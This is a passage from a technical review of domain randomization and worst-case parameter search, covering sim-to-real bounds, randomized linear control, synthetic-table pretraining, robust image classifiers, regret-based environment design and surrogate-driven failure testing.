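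Some of the ranges were narrow. The researchers first placed the simulated camera by hand to match the real one, then moved it within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 centimetres, turned it by up to 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) in each direction and scaled its field of view by up to 5%. They kept the height of the table fixed. In effect, they randomized a parameter less when it was easy to measure roughly than when it was difficult to guess well.

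On 480 real webcam images, the detectors were off by about 1.5 centimetres on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated images. This sim-to-real gap was sizeable but small enough for grasping. A real robot using two of the detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts on cluttered tables.

Experiments that removed one source of variation at a time better show why this works. Without distractors in training, the average error on real images with distractors rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Without camera variation, the error for an object on its own rose from 1.3 to 2.0 centimetres, although the real camera never moved. Added image noise made almost no difference. Accuracy fell sharply with fewer than 1,000 different texture arrangements. With 1,000 arrangements, 10,000 training images were hardly better than 1,000, so new textures mattered more than new object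 positions.

The real table was strictly outside the support of the training distribution, because its surface was not a plain colour, a gradient or a checker pattern. Neither were the tape and wires on the floor. The detector probably still worked because the correct answer doesn't depend on texture, so it could learn to ignore texture. This is good evidence for randomizing quantities that a model should ignore, but weaker evidence for randomizing quantities like friction, which change what the robot should do.

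### Why memory matters for dynamics

When the varied parameters are physical, the policy trains to maximize reward over many episodes, each with newly drawn, hidden values of parameters such as mass and friction. If it sees only the current state, it must settle on one compromise for the whole range. Suppose a robot's steering may be wired backwards, and at every step a target appears at random on its left or right. The robot earns 1 for turning towards the target. If a policy without memory turns towards the target with probability $p$ under normal wiring, it does so with probability $1-p$ under reversed wiring. Over $H$ steps, its average reward therefore falls at least $H/2$ short of the maximum, $H$, under one of the wirings, however long it trains.

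A policy with memory can turn once, observe which way it went, and steer correctly from then on, losing at most one step. Training on both wirings rewards this experiment, so nobody has to program it. Many systems use a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, for the same purpose. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of OpenAI's 2018 robot hand, whose simulator drew surface friction and joint damping from continuous intervals. The policy then needed no further training on the real hand.

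### A bound on the sim-to-real gap

Chen and colleagues turned this intuition into theorems. They define the gap of a policy $\pi$ as the reward it gives up in the real world compared with the best possible policy there:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi) = V^{*}_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}.$$

With rewards between 0 and 1 and $H$ steps, the largest possible gap is $H$. If the gap grows more slowly than $H$, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero.

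The theorems rest on some strong assumptions:

- One of the candidate simulators matches the real world exactly (the version for continuous ranges also needs enough other simulators close to it).
- Training finds the policy with the best average reward over all the simulators, among all policies that can use the full history.
- The sets of states and actions are finite, though they may be very large.
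- In every simulator, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most $D$ steps on average.

The last assumption excludes irreversible mistakes. A policy that learns about its surroundings by trial and error can't keep learning after a mistake such as crashing a drone. Chen and colleagues show that without this assumption, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$.

For $M$ candidate simulators, their general bound is

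$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) = O\!\left(D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ is the policy that domain randomization returns under ideal training. The proof has two parts, and the first explains why the number of simulators matters so much. Let $g_m(\pi)$ be the gap that $\pi$ would have if simulator $m$ were the real world. Suppose there is some policy $\hat\pi$ whose gap is at most $C$ in every simulator. Since $\pi_{\text{DR}}$ has the best average reward, it also has the smallest total gap, and no gap is negative, so

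$$g_{\text{real}}(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m(\pi_{\text{DR}}) \;\le\; \sum_{m=1}^{M} g_m(\hat\pi) \;\le\; MC.$$

The second part builds such a $\hat\pi$ from an exploration algorithm that learns about its environment while acting in it. Its gap $C$ is of order $D\sqrt{MH\log(MH)}$, and multiplying $C$ by $M$ gives the bound.

The extra factor of $M$ comes from the average objective, because the one simulator in which the policy does badly could be the real world. The policy $\hat\pi$ avoids the factor because its guarantee holds in each simulator separately, which is an argument for a worst-case objective. Chen and colleagues also prove that for some sets of $M$ simulators, every policy has a gap of at least order $\sqrt{DMH}$. Ignoring the logarithm, doubling the number of simulators multiplies the upper bound by about 2.8 and the lower bound by 1.4, so the gap could grow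 much more slowly than the upper bound.

If every pair of simulators differs clearly in at least one situation, the policy can identify the real one. The gap then grows only logarithmically with $H$, but still with $M^3$. With $\delta$ as the smallest such difference between any two simulators and $S$ as the number of states, the bound is

$$O\!\left(\frac{D M^3 \log(MH)\log^2(SMH/\delta)}{\delta^4}\right).$$

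*Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* claims a tighter bound for this case, of order $M^3\log(MH)$, which removes some of the logarithmic factors but is still cubic in $M$.

The general bound is smaller than the trivial bound $H$ only when $H$ exceeds $D^2M^3\log(MH)$, up to an unknown constant factor. If $D = 10$, the constant is 1, and the robot acts 100 times a second, reaching that point takes about four and a half hours of continuous operation with 10 candidate simulators. With 1,000 candidates, which is ten values for each of three parameters, it takes more than 1,100 years. The theorem shows that randomization and memory can work together in principle, but it can't explain why policies succeed in episodes of a few seconds.

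Real ranges are continuous, so $M$ is infinite. In that case Chen and colleagues replace the number of simulators with the probability $\nu_\epsilon$ of drawing one within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real world. The bound becomes

$$O\!\left(\frac{D\sqrt{d_e H \log(H\mathcal{N})}}{\nu_\epsilon} + L\epsilon\right),$$

where $d_e$ and $\mathcal{N}$ measure the complexity of the simulator family and $L$ limits how fast the policy's reward can change between neighbouring simulators. If only 1% of draws land close to reality, the first term is 100 times as large as it would be if all of them did. And if the user doubles the width of one uniform range when reality was already inside it, $\nu_\epsilon$ halves and the first term at least doubles. Broad ranges therefore protect against missing the truth, but even in this theory they have a cost.

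### Randomized linear control

Chen and colleagues assume that training finds the best policy. Whether an actual algorithm does so is hard to prove for neural networks, so several researchers have turned to a simpler problem. In linear quadratic control, the state evolves as

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + w_t,$$

where $w_t$ is noise and the controller applies $u_t = -Kx_t$. The cost $J(K,z)$ is the long-run average of a quadratic penalty on states and actions. Randomization makes the matrices $A$ and $B$ depend on $z$, and the aim is to find the single $K$ with the lowest average cost over $p_{\text{aug}}(z)$.

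This controller has no memory, so it can't identify the system and adapt to it. But averaging is less dangerous here than in Chen and colleagues' problem. If $K$ fails to stabilize even 1% of the systems, their cost is infinite and so is the average. Minimizing the average therefore never sacrifices stability on a small part of the range for better performance elsewhere, as it could if the penalty for failure were limited.

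Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, studied how quickly a controller improves with more data from the real system. With a well-chosen sampling distribution, domain randomization improves at the best possible asymptotic rate, matching a controller that treats the estimated system as the true one. With little data, robust control, which designs for the worst case, did better because it can stabilize a system that is known only roughly. Randomization's rate depends on choosing the distribution well, so the result doesn't support wide ranges for their own sake.

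The same group's *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (2025) studied whether gradient descent converges on this problem. It used a fixed sample of systems, which leaves a small error because the sample only approximates the full distribution. *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* instead draws new systems at every gradient step, as robotics researchers usually do. It proves that, with high probability, this method gets within any chosen distance of the lowest average cost if the initial controller stabilizes every system and the systems are sufficiently alike.

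The second condition is extremely tight. The spread of $A$ and $B$ may be at most

$$\frac{1}{50{,}000 \cdot \max(\|\bar\theta\|, 1)\cdot J^6},$$

where $\|\bar\theta\|$ is the largest norm of the matrices and $J$ is the optimal cost of a single system. Under the paper's other assumptions, $J$ is at least the number of state variables. A cart-pole, a pole hinged to a moving cart, has four, so the matrices may differ by no more than about five billionths. The paper itself calls such conditions very restrictive.

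Its numerical test went far beyond them, with pole lengths from 0.2 to 0.8 metres. Across 1,000 runs, drawing eight new systems at each step gave controllers with lower and more consistent costs than optimizing for eight fixed ones, but took 22% more computing time. This gives some experimental support, where the proof doesn't apply, to the advice to redraw parameters often.

The most recent result, *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026), replaces gradient descent with an algorithm that keeps the sampled systems stable and never increases their average cost between iterations. In general, the algorithm is proven only to approach points where the gradient is zero. Proving that it reaches the global optimum, with the error shrinking by a constant factor per step, again requires gradient dominance, an extra condition under which a small gradient implies a nearly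 optimal cost.

### Recent tests in simulation and on hardware

Haridevan, Kang and Shan (2026), in *GzDRL*, trained policies for a simulated quadrotor that balances an inverted pendulum. They trained one policy with fixed parameters and another with the mass, inertia and actuator response times multiplied by separate random factors between 0.9 and 1.1, redrawn every ten episodes. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomized parameters, the policy trained with variation averaged 643, while the one trained with fixed parameters averaged 440. The policy trained with variation had scored slightly lower in training (398 against 428), as one would expect if varied conditions are harder to learn.

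The 46% improvement is large, and with 1,000 episodes it is unlikely to be luck in the test draws. But the test used the same simulator as training, apparently with the same parameter ranges, so it shows interpolation within the augmentation range. Haridevan and colleagues also flew a real drone without further training, with an average position error of 20 centimetres over nine flights. Those flights aren't evidence for randomization, because they used a different policy, which followed a path without a pendulum, and nothing in the paper indicates that it was trained with randomized parameters.

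Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, did compare ranges on hardware. Their task was to swing a hanging pole upright by moving the cart beneath it. A first policy, trained without randomization, switched the motor so violently that it broke a plastic wheel within two seconds. They then added a filter that smooths the motor voltage, and trained several new policies:

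| Parameters varied in training | Range | Reached upright in simulation, strongest disturbance | Real cart-pole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All physical parameters | ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| Three motor parameters | ±5% | 100 of 100 | Worked |
| Three motor parameters and hinge damping | ±10% | 88 of 100 | Failed |
| None | – | 82 or 83 of 100 | Failed |

The three randomized policies in the table also used a curriculum, a schedule that widens the ranges from zero to their full width during training. Without it, the policy with four varied parameters never reached the upright position, even in undisturbed simulations. (Other methods widen the ranges automatically as the policy improves.)

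Xu and Tran suggest that the broader ranges may have included unrealistic systems. This fits Chen and colleagues' bound, which worsens as the ranges broaden. Xu and Tran's policy also takes only the current state as input, so it can't identify which system it is controlling. But the experiment can't isolate the effect of range width, because the successful policy and the failed ones differed in which parameters were varied as well as in how widely. There was also no version of the successful policy without the curriculum. Xu and Tran describe their evidence as limited.

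A separate policy that keeps the pole upright once it is there caused less trouble. It trained on an accurate model with no randomization and worked on the real machine, even after taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees. When a good model is available and conditions hardly change, broad randomization may be unnecessary.

Among the studies in this section, tests on real hardware therefore give the strongest support for randomizing images. The 2026 dynamics tests showed a clear gain in one simulator, but only one policy worked on a real cart-pole, and it was trained with the narrowest ranges the researchers tried.

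### Learning from synthetic tables

Models for tabular data, such as spreadsheets of patients or customers, apply the same idea on a much larger scale. Here $z$ is the entire process that produced a table, rather than a friction coefficient. Noah Hollmann, Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced the best-known example, TabPFN, in 2022. They generated a huge number of artificial tables, largely from random networks of cause and effect, and trained a transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) to fill in hidden labels. Given a real table with some labelled rows, the model predicts the missing labels in a single pass without changing its weights.

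If $D$ now stands for the labelled rows, $x$ for a new row and $y$ for its label, training minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_{\text{aug}}}\,\mathbb{E}_{D,x,y \mid z}\big[-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)\big].$$

A perfectly trained model would output

$$q(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid D)\, dz.$$

It would weight every process in the prior by how well that process explains the labelled rows, then average the predictions. The model uses the labelled rows to infer $z$, as a robot policy uses its memory. The 2025 version, published in *Nature*, is designed for tables of up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, and it beat carefully tuned conventional methods in the reported benchmarks of that size. TabPFN-2.5, released later in 2025, raised the limits to 50,000 rows and 2,000 columns. Because the benchmark results are on real tables, the artificial tables used for training must resemble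 many real ones in the ways that matter for prediction.

Much less is known about tables unlike those drawn from the prior. If no process in the prior fits the data, adding rows brings the formula at best to the closest wrong process. A trained network may do better or worse than the formula. Thomas Nagler's 2023 analysis of such models separates random from systematic error. The random error shrinks as the table grows, even beyond the sizes used in training, but the systematic error disappears only if the model relies mainly on rows similar to the one it is predicting, which the architecture does not guarantee.

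Changes over time are an example, because in the original prior, the same process generates the labelled rows and the new ones. In 2024, Kai Helli and colleagues trained a version on artificial tables whose causal relationships drift, and it predicted later data more accurately than the original on their benchmark of shifting datasets. Unlike most robot engineers, users of tabular models can hold back some labelled rows from the real table and check the model's accuracy before relying on it. That check reveals a poor match between the table and the prior, but it can't detect a change that happens after the last labelled row.

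## The case for searching for the hardest parameters

Random draws become less useful as a model improves, because it can already handle most of the conditions they produce. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, re-ran a simulated car-parking agent after training and found that it failed on 1.4% of the configurations. At that rate, 50 random configurations would include fewer than one failure on average, so if the agent were still training, it would be practising almost entirely on configurations it could already handle.

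Worst-case search avoids this by looking for the parameters on which the current model does worst. Its supporters' second reason, which came up in the analysis by Chen and colleagues, is that a policy with the best average over many simulators can still do badly in the one that matches the real world.

### One update by hand

The worst-case objective introduced earlier was

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{z \in Z_{\text{aug}}} L(\theta, z).$$

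Training alternates between two steps. The inner step holds the weights $\theta$ fixed and looks for the $z$ with the highest loss. The outer step holds that $z$ fixed and updates the weights to reduce the loss. If only one value of $z$ gives the highest loss, the gradient of the maximum loss is the gradient of the loss at that value (Danskin's theorem), so the outer step is ordinary training on a hard case.

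A deliberately crude model has one weight, $\theta$, which is the frequency it predicts for every pendulum. Its loss on a pendulum with frequency $z$ is $(\theta - z)^2$. The range contains four candidate frequencies, and $\theta$ is currently 3.

| Candidate $z$ | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss | 6.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gradient, $2(\theta - z)$ | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

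The inner step picks 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the outer step moves the guess from 3 to 2.5, and the highest loss falls from 6.25 to 4. Averaging the four gradients gives 1.25, which moves the guess only to 2.875 and lowers the highest loss only to 5.64. A single random draw is even less reliable, because it picks an easy candidate three times in four. If that candidate is 3.5, the guess moves to 3.1 and the highest loss rises to 6.76.

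With many small steps, average training settles on 2.375, the mean of the candidates, and worst-case training settles on 2, halfway between the extremes. Worst-case training therefore has a lower maximum loss (2.25 instead of 3.52) but a higher average loss (1.44 instead of 1.30). Its answer also depends entirely on the candidates at the two ends of the range, so a badly chosen range does more harm (the next section covers how to choose it). Worst-case training also needed four loss evaluations per gradient step.

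### Model-based robust training

For image classifiers, Robey and colleagues turned this alternation into three algorithms. All three use the generators described earlier, such as a network that adds snow to a photograph, and all three train on generated and original images together. For a minibatch of $m$ images, the simplest form of the gradient is

$$g = \nabla_\theta \sum_{j=1}^{m} \big[\ell(\theta; G(z_j, u_j)) + \lambda\, \ell(\theta; u_j)\big],$$

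where $u_j$ is an original image with its label, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the originals count. The algorithms differ in how they choose $z_j$:

- Model-based robust training (MRT-$k$) draws $k$ random sets of parameters, each with one value per image, and keeps the set with the highest total loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT-$k$) starts from zero and takes $k$ steps of gradient ascent on the loss, returning to the allowed range whenever a step leaves it.
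- Model-based data augmentation (MDA-$k$) draws $k$ random values for each image and trains on all of them.

MDA is broad randomization under another name, so the paper contains a direct comparison between searching and sampling with the same generators.

Robey and colleagues tested MRT on harder conditions than those in training, using CURE-TSR, a dataset of street signs with severity levels from 0 (clear) to 5 (for snow, a full blizzard). They trained the generator on unlabelled images at levels 0 and 2, and the classifier with MRT-10 on labelled images from level 0 only. They compared it with two classifiers trained on labelled images from both levels, one with ordinary training and the other with standard adversarial training, which adds small worst-case changes to the pixels. The table gives the accuracy of all three classifiers in percent.

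| Condition | Level | Ordinary | Pixel-adversarial | MRT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Snow | 3 | 86.5 | 82.9 | 88.0 |
| | 5 | 60.9 | 61.8 | 70.7 |
| Haze | 3 | 55.2 | 83.8 | 83.9 |
| | 5 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 70.1 |
| Decolorization | 3 | 87.9 | 84.7 | 90.5 |
| | 5 | 78.8 | 64.9 | 89.4 |
| Rain | 3 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 |
| | 5 | 66.9 | 60.5 | 74.8 |

For snow, haze and decolorization, MRT's lead over the better competitor grows from at most 3 points at level 3 to between 9 and 17 at level 5. For rain, the lead stays at about 8 points. These are large gains for a method that uses fewer labels, but they are better evidence for the generator than for the search, because the test didn't include MDA.

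The paper also compares MRT and MDA on 16 shifts in brightness, contrast, colour and weather. MRT was more accurate on eight, MDA was more accurate on seven, and they tied on one, with no difference larger than 3 points. In these tests, searching for the hardest parameters had little advantage over sampling them.

This may be because MRT's printed algorithm performs a much weaker search than its text describes. The text describes a search for each image's own worst parameters, but the algorithm compares total losses over the whole minibatch. Suppose the losses of different images vary independently and roughly normally, with standard deviation $\sigma$. The worst of ten draws for a single image is then about $1.5\sigma$ above average. The worst of ten totals over 64 images is only about $0.2\sigma$ per image above average, because hard and easy draws mostly cancel out. MRT as printed would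 therefore train on images barely harder than random ones.

Results for different values of $k$ fit this explanation. On one brightness shift in photographs of house numbers, MRT's accuracy rose from 81.2% with one draw to 83.2% with 20, then fell to 82.5% with 50. With one draw, MRT and MDA are the same algorithm, yet their reported accuracies differ by half a point, so gains of a point or two are weak evidence of a real improvement.

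The gradient-based version, MAT, gave inconsistent results. It beat the other two by 14 points on a brightness shift in traffic signs and lost to them by about 19 on a contrast shift in house numbers. When $k$ was varied on the brightness shift, its accuracy fell from 81.9% with one gradient step to between 75.6% and 79.9% with more. Robey and colleagues suggest that more steps find more challenging variation. With a learned generator, a stronger search may also find parameters that produce unrealistic images. They showed that generator quality matters. Classifiers were more robust when trained with snapshots from later in the generator's training, while the earliest snapshots produced noise and hardly helped.

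Robey, Pappas and Hassani (2021), in *Model-Based Domain Generalization*, removed the inner maximization altogether. If $f$ is the classifier, they minimize its loss on the original images subject to

$$f(u) = f(G(z,u)) \quad \text{for all } z.$$

When a prediction does not depend on $z$, its loss doesn't either, so there is no worst $z$ to search for. The reformulation assumes that $z$ never changes the correct answer, as with the stain colours that differ between hospitals' microscope images. It therefore suits textures and lighting, but not friction or mass.

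### Ways to run the inner search

The simplest search, worst-of-$k$, draws $k$ random parameter values and keeps the one with the highest loss. If hard values fill a fraction $p$ of the range, the chance of drawing at least one is $1-(1-p)^k$. With ten draws, this chance is 65% if hard values fill a tenth of the range, but less than 10% if they fill a hundredth.

A grid search will not miss a hard region wider than its spacing, but the number of points multiplies with every added parameter. Gradient ascent follows the slope of the loss and stops at the nearest peak. It requires a generator with usable derivatives. Evolutionary search needs only the loss values. It tests a group of candidates, moves towards those with the highest loss, and repeats.

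In 2019, Logan Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways of searching for the hardest parameters in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated images by up to 30 degrees in either direction and shifted them horizontally and vertically by up to about a tenth of their width, so the search had three parameters. A standard classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, was right on about 93% of unmodified images. Choosing the transformation with 200 steps of gradient ascent reduced its accuracy only to about 63%. Using the worst of ten random draws reduced it to about 20%, and using the worst of 775 combinations on a grid reduced it to about 3%.

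Ten random guesses lowered accuracy far more than 200 gradient steps did. When Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift, they found many separate peaks, and gradient ascent tends to get stuck on a low one. Gradient ascent works well for attacks on individual pixels because a search over thousands of pixels nearly always has some uphill direction left, while a search over three parameters has few ways off a minor peak.

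They also trained classifiers on the worst of ten draws for each image. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under the full grid rose from about 3% to 59% with random transformations and to 69% with the worst of ten. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, it rose from about 31% to 33% with random transformations and to 53% with the worst of ten.

These results favour search far more than those of Robey and colleagues do, probably for two reasons. Engstrom and colleagues chose the worst draw for each image rather than for a whole minibatch. They also measured accuracy under the worst transformation, which is what worst-case training improves, whereas Robey and colleagues used test images whose conditions were not chosen to be hard for the classifier. Searching may therefore help little if a user expects ordinary conditions, but it can help a lot if the user needs reliability across the whole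 range.

### Errors close to correctly classified images

Even a model trained on a very large random sample can get images wrong that are close to ones it gets right. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) rendered about half a million images of 3D objects in 11 categories, with 1,000 random combinations of camera and lighting for each object. The camera had ten parameters for its position, direction, tilt and field of view. Each scene had one to four lights, with 11 parameters per light. All test images came from the same parameter ranges, so none were out of support.

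Their method, CMA-Search, uses an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES. One search over the camera goes as follows:

1. Start from the parameters of a correctly classified image.
2. Draw a group of candidates from a normal distribution centred on those parameters.
3. Render each candidate and classify the image. If the classifier is wrong, stop.
4. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the classifier's output probability, and shift and reshape the normal distribution towards the ones that came closest to an error.
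5. Repeat for up to 15 rounds, staying inside the training ranges.

For a ResNet18, a common image classifier, the search over camera parameters found an error from 71% of starting images, with an average change of 1.8% in the camera's position. The search over lighting succeeded for 42%, with an average change of 6.5%. Three transformer models failed more often, on 85 or 86% of images in the camera search and 51 to 65% in the lighting search. The camera search succeeded less often on two networks designed to tolerate shifts in the image, at 45% and 53%. Each rate comes from ten repeats with 20 starting images, so it could easily be off by several points.

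The ResNet18 also misclassified 25% of randomly drawn test images of objects it had trained on. If errors were equally likely for all objects, four or five random draws would produce at least one error about 70% of the time. The search's 71% is therefore less remarkable than how close its errors were to images that the network classified correctly. Madan and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which camera positions or lighting caused errors, so a user can't simply add more training images from one difficult region. The half-million images also cover the parameter space sparsely. Even a scene with one light has 21 parameters, and a grid of half a million points would have fewer than two values for each.

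Training on the errors a search finds doesn't always help to remove them. On a simpler problem, with points from two separate 100-dimensional boxes, Madan and colleagues added 20,000 errors found by the search to 100,000 training points and retrained the network. The search still found errors from every starting point. They reason that the added errors came from the same distribution as the rest of the data, so they did little more than modestly enlarge the training set. The test doesn't rule out methods like MRT, which repeat the search at every model update.

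Liu, Kortylewski and Yuille (2023), in *PoseExaminer*, did report a benefit from retraining, for models that estimate a person's pose from a photograph. Their search uses several reinforcement-learning agents, which start at different random points in a 32-dimensional space of body poses and look for poses on which the model makes large errors. A penalty for being close together keeps the agents from all finding the same failure. The search then expands each failure into a region by widening the range of every joint angle until the errors are no longer large. Fine-tuning on poses from these regions improved performance on two standard benchmarks of real images. The result may differ from that of the 100-dimensional test partly because a whole region of failures provides more varied training data than isolated points. The poses were also often missing from the original training data.

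### Active domain randomization

The image searches above need a loss for every candidate. In robotics, measuring how well a policy does at one parameter setting takes at least one full episode, and often several, so even finding the worst of ten settings takes at least ten episodes. In *Active Domain Randomization* (2019), Bhairav Mehta, Manfred Diaz and colleagues proposed a signal that requires less simulation. A group of learned samplers proposes simulator parameters, and the policy runs once with those parameters and once in a reference simulator with default settings. A discriminator network learns to tell the two recordings apart, and the samplers earn a reward when it succeeds. Another term in the samplers' objective keeps the samplers spread out.

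In a simulated lunar landing with variable engine strength, the samplers came to favour weak engines, which make landing hardest, and the resulting policies were more robust than those trained with uniform draws. The researchers reported similar gains in other simulated tasks and on a real robot arm.

The method assumes that the policy needs practice in the settings where it moves differently. This is plausible for weak engines. But a stronger engine also changes the motion, and the policy might handle it without trouble. The samplers would then earn a reward for choosing an easy setting, so the method searches for unusual behaviour and only indirectly for poor performance.

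### Cost, local maxima and caution

Critics say that search also wastes computation, because an MRT-10 update generates and classifies ten versions of every image but computes a gradient for only one. With the same computing time, random sampling could make several updates on fresh data. Search also becomes less competitive as the number of parameters grows. Robey and colleagues therefore advise keeping the generator's parameter space small enough to search but large enough to capture the variation, and used two parameters for small images and eight for larger ones. Search is easier to justify when failures are rare and a test takes little computation compared with a training step.

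No practical method guarantees finding the true maximum in many dimensions. Gradient ascent and CMA-Search both search near their starting points, so a model that does well on the parameters they find may still fail badly elsewhere in the range. Starting from many points helps, as does adding a term that rewards searches for staying apart. For training, though, the exact maximum may not be necessary. Engstrom and colleagues' classifiers improved a great deal when trained with ten draws per image, although ten draws seldom include the worst of 775 combinations.

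A model that trains only on the hardest cases can also become overcautious. A walking robot trained for the most slippery floor in its range may shuffle on every floor. In the toy model above, training on the hardest cases raised the average loss from 1.30 to 1.44. Several methods therefore soften the objective. MRT keeps the original images in its loss, and the probabilistic objective described earlier leaves out a small fraction of the worst perturbations. EPOpt, introduced by Aravind Rajeswaran and colleagues in 2016, trains a robot policy on a chosen worst fraction of its simulated episodes, such as the worst tenth, instead of the single worst. However, in the linear control problems of Fujinami and colleagues, worst-case design did better when there was little data about the real system.

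### Impossible cases and regret

If the range includes conditions that no policy can handle, a worst-case search will find them and stay there. Suppose a robot earns the following rewards on three floors, where the second column gives the reward of the best possible policy for each floor:

| Floor | Best possible | Policy A | Policy B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dry | 10 | 10 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Wet | 8 | 4 | 6 |
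| Sheer ice | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the dry floor, policy B earns 4 points for arriving and 3 for speed. Both policies do worst on sheer ice, where they score 0, so they tie under the worst-case objective. If the search kept returning to the ice, neither policy would learn anything about wet floors either.

The usual answer is to maximize regret instead of loss. Regret is Chen and colleagues' sim-to-real gap, computed at any parameter value $z$ instead of only in the real world:

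$$\mathrm{Regret}(\pi, z) = V^{*}(z) - V^{\pi}(z).$$

The regret on ice is 0, so a search for the highest regret does not select ice. Policy A's largest regret is 4, on the wet floor, and policy B's is 3, on the dry floor. Comparing the policies by their largest regret therefore favours B, although A has the higher average reward.

Nobody knows $V^{*}(z)$, so in 2020 Michael Dennis, Natasha Jaques and colleagues proposed PAIRED, which estimates it with a second policy. A third network designs environments, such as mazes, and is trained to maximize the difference between the second policy's reward and the first's. The difference is zero in an impossible maze, so the designer does best with mazes that the second policy can solve and the first cannot. In their experiments, the designer produced increasingly complex mazes, and the first policy did better on unfamiliar mazes than policies trained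 with random mazes or a pure worst-case designer.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the second policy is. If neither policy can solve a solvable maze, the estimated regret is zero and the designer avoids that maze. In 2021, Minqi Jiang and colleagues found that a simpler method could do better. It generates mazes at random, keeps those with high estimated regret, and trains on them repeatedly. In 2022, Jack Parker-Holder and colleagues added small random edits to the kept mazes, which makes the method a form of evolutionary search.

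Two studies from 2024 found further problems. Alexander Rutherford and colleagues showed that common estimates of regret did not track true regret well. They instead chose environments by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. This score is zero for environments that the policy always or never solves and highest for those it solves half the time. Michael Beukman and colleagues pointed out that some regret can't be reduced, because the policy lacks the information to do better. For example, a search for the highest regret could keep returning to the robot without memory whose steering may be reversed, and neglect problems that training could fix.

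### Searching with learned surrogates

Recent work on testing speeds up the search with a surrogate, a fast learned model that predicts which parameter values will make the system fail. Only the values predicted most likely to cause failure are then tested in the simulator or on the real machine.

Earlier surrogates mostly predicted success or failure directly from the parameters. The surrogate in DREAMTEST is a world model, which predicts step by step what the agent will observe, what it will do and when the episode will end. It learns this from the agent's own training log, so it needs no extra simulation. For a candidate $z$, it imagines $K$ episodes and computes the score

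$$s(z) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} P_{k}(\text{end at } t)\, f_{k,t},$$

where $f_{k,t}$ is the predicted chance that episode $k$ counts as a failure if it ends at step $t$. Xu and colleagues tested it on parking, a walking humanoid and a small self-driving car called DonkeyCar. Each method could propose 50 configurations for the simulator, and only failures not already in the training log counted. The third column below is a simple estimate, 50 times the failure rate that Xu and colleagues measured for the trained agent.

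| Task | Parameters | Expected from 50 random tests | Best competing surrogate | DREAMTEST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking | 24 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 14.5 |
| Humanoid | 47 | 3.3 | 17.6 | 21.5 |
| DonkeyCar | 24 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 12.2 |

DREAMTEST's lead over the best competing surrogate was statistically significant for parking and DonkeyCar, but not for the humanoid. The estimates for random testing suggest that search helps most when failures are rare. DREAMTEST found about 20 times as many failures as the random-testing estimate for parking, and about twice as many for DonkeyCar. The best competing surrogate on DonkeyCar hardly beat that estimate.

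How the surrogate chose candidates also mattered. On the humanoid and DonkeyCar, the best results came from drawing 3,000 random configurations and ranking them by score. Methods that modified known failures did worse on DonkeyCar because much of their search repeated those failures. Random draws are therefore still useful within a search if a model that takes little compute can discard most of them.

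Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, address the case where even the simulator is unreliable. They combine many cheap tests on a proxy, such as a simulator, with a few on the target system, such as a real robot. Near each candidate, they estimate the severity of failure as

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat y_i - \beta y_i\big) + \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j.$$

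Here $\hat y_i$ is a surrogate's prediction for the target system, $y_i$ and $y_j$ are results from the proxy, and $\beta$ depends on how closely the proxy and target are related. If they are only weakly related, $\beta$ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the surrogate. This happened in a driving task where the correlation in failure regions was about 0.15, and the proxy helped only slightly. It helped more in a vision task with a correlation of about 0.5.

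The method also rewards candidates that are far from earlier tests. In the vision task, 24% of the full method's tests found failures at the lower of two severity thresholds, with a coverage score of 0.78. Removing both this reward and a step that spreads out each batch raised the failure rate to 32%, but the failures were much closer together, and coverage fell to 0.48. Searching for distance alone gave the highest coverage, 0.91, but only 11% of tests found failures. A tester who wants to know all the ways a system can fail would probably accept fewer failures for more variety. On a real four-legged robot, the full method found severe failures that a competing search missed entirely, though the experiment had only two runs of 30 tests each.

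Both studies measured how many failures a search finds, but neither tested whether retraining on those failures makes the system more robust. Anyone who retrains has to keep searching, because the hardest parameters change as the model learns. When Xu and colleagues re-ran configurations from the parking log with the fully trained agent, more than half of those recorded as failures no longer failed, while 20 that had once succeeded did.

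## The case for fitting the range to evidence

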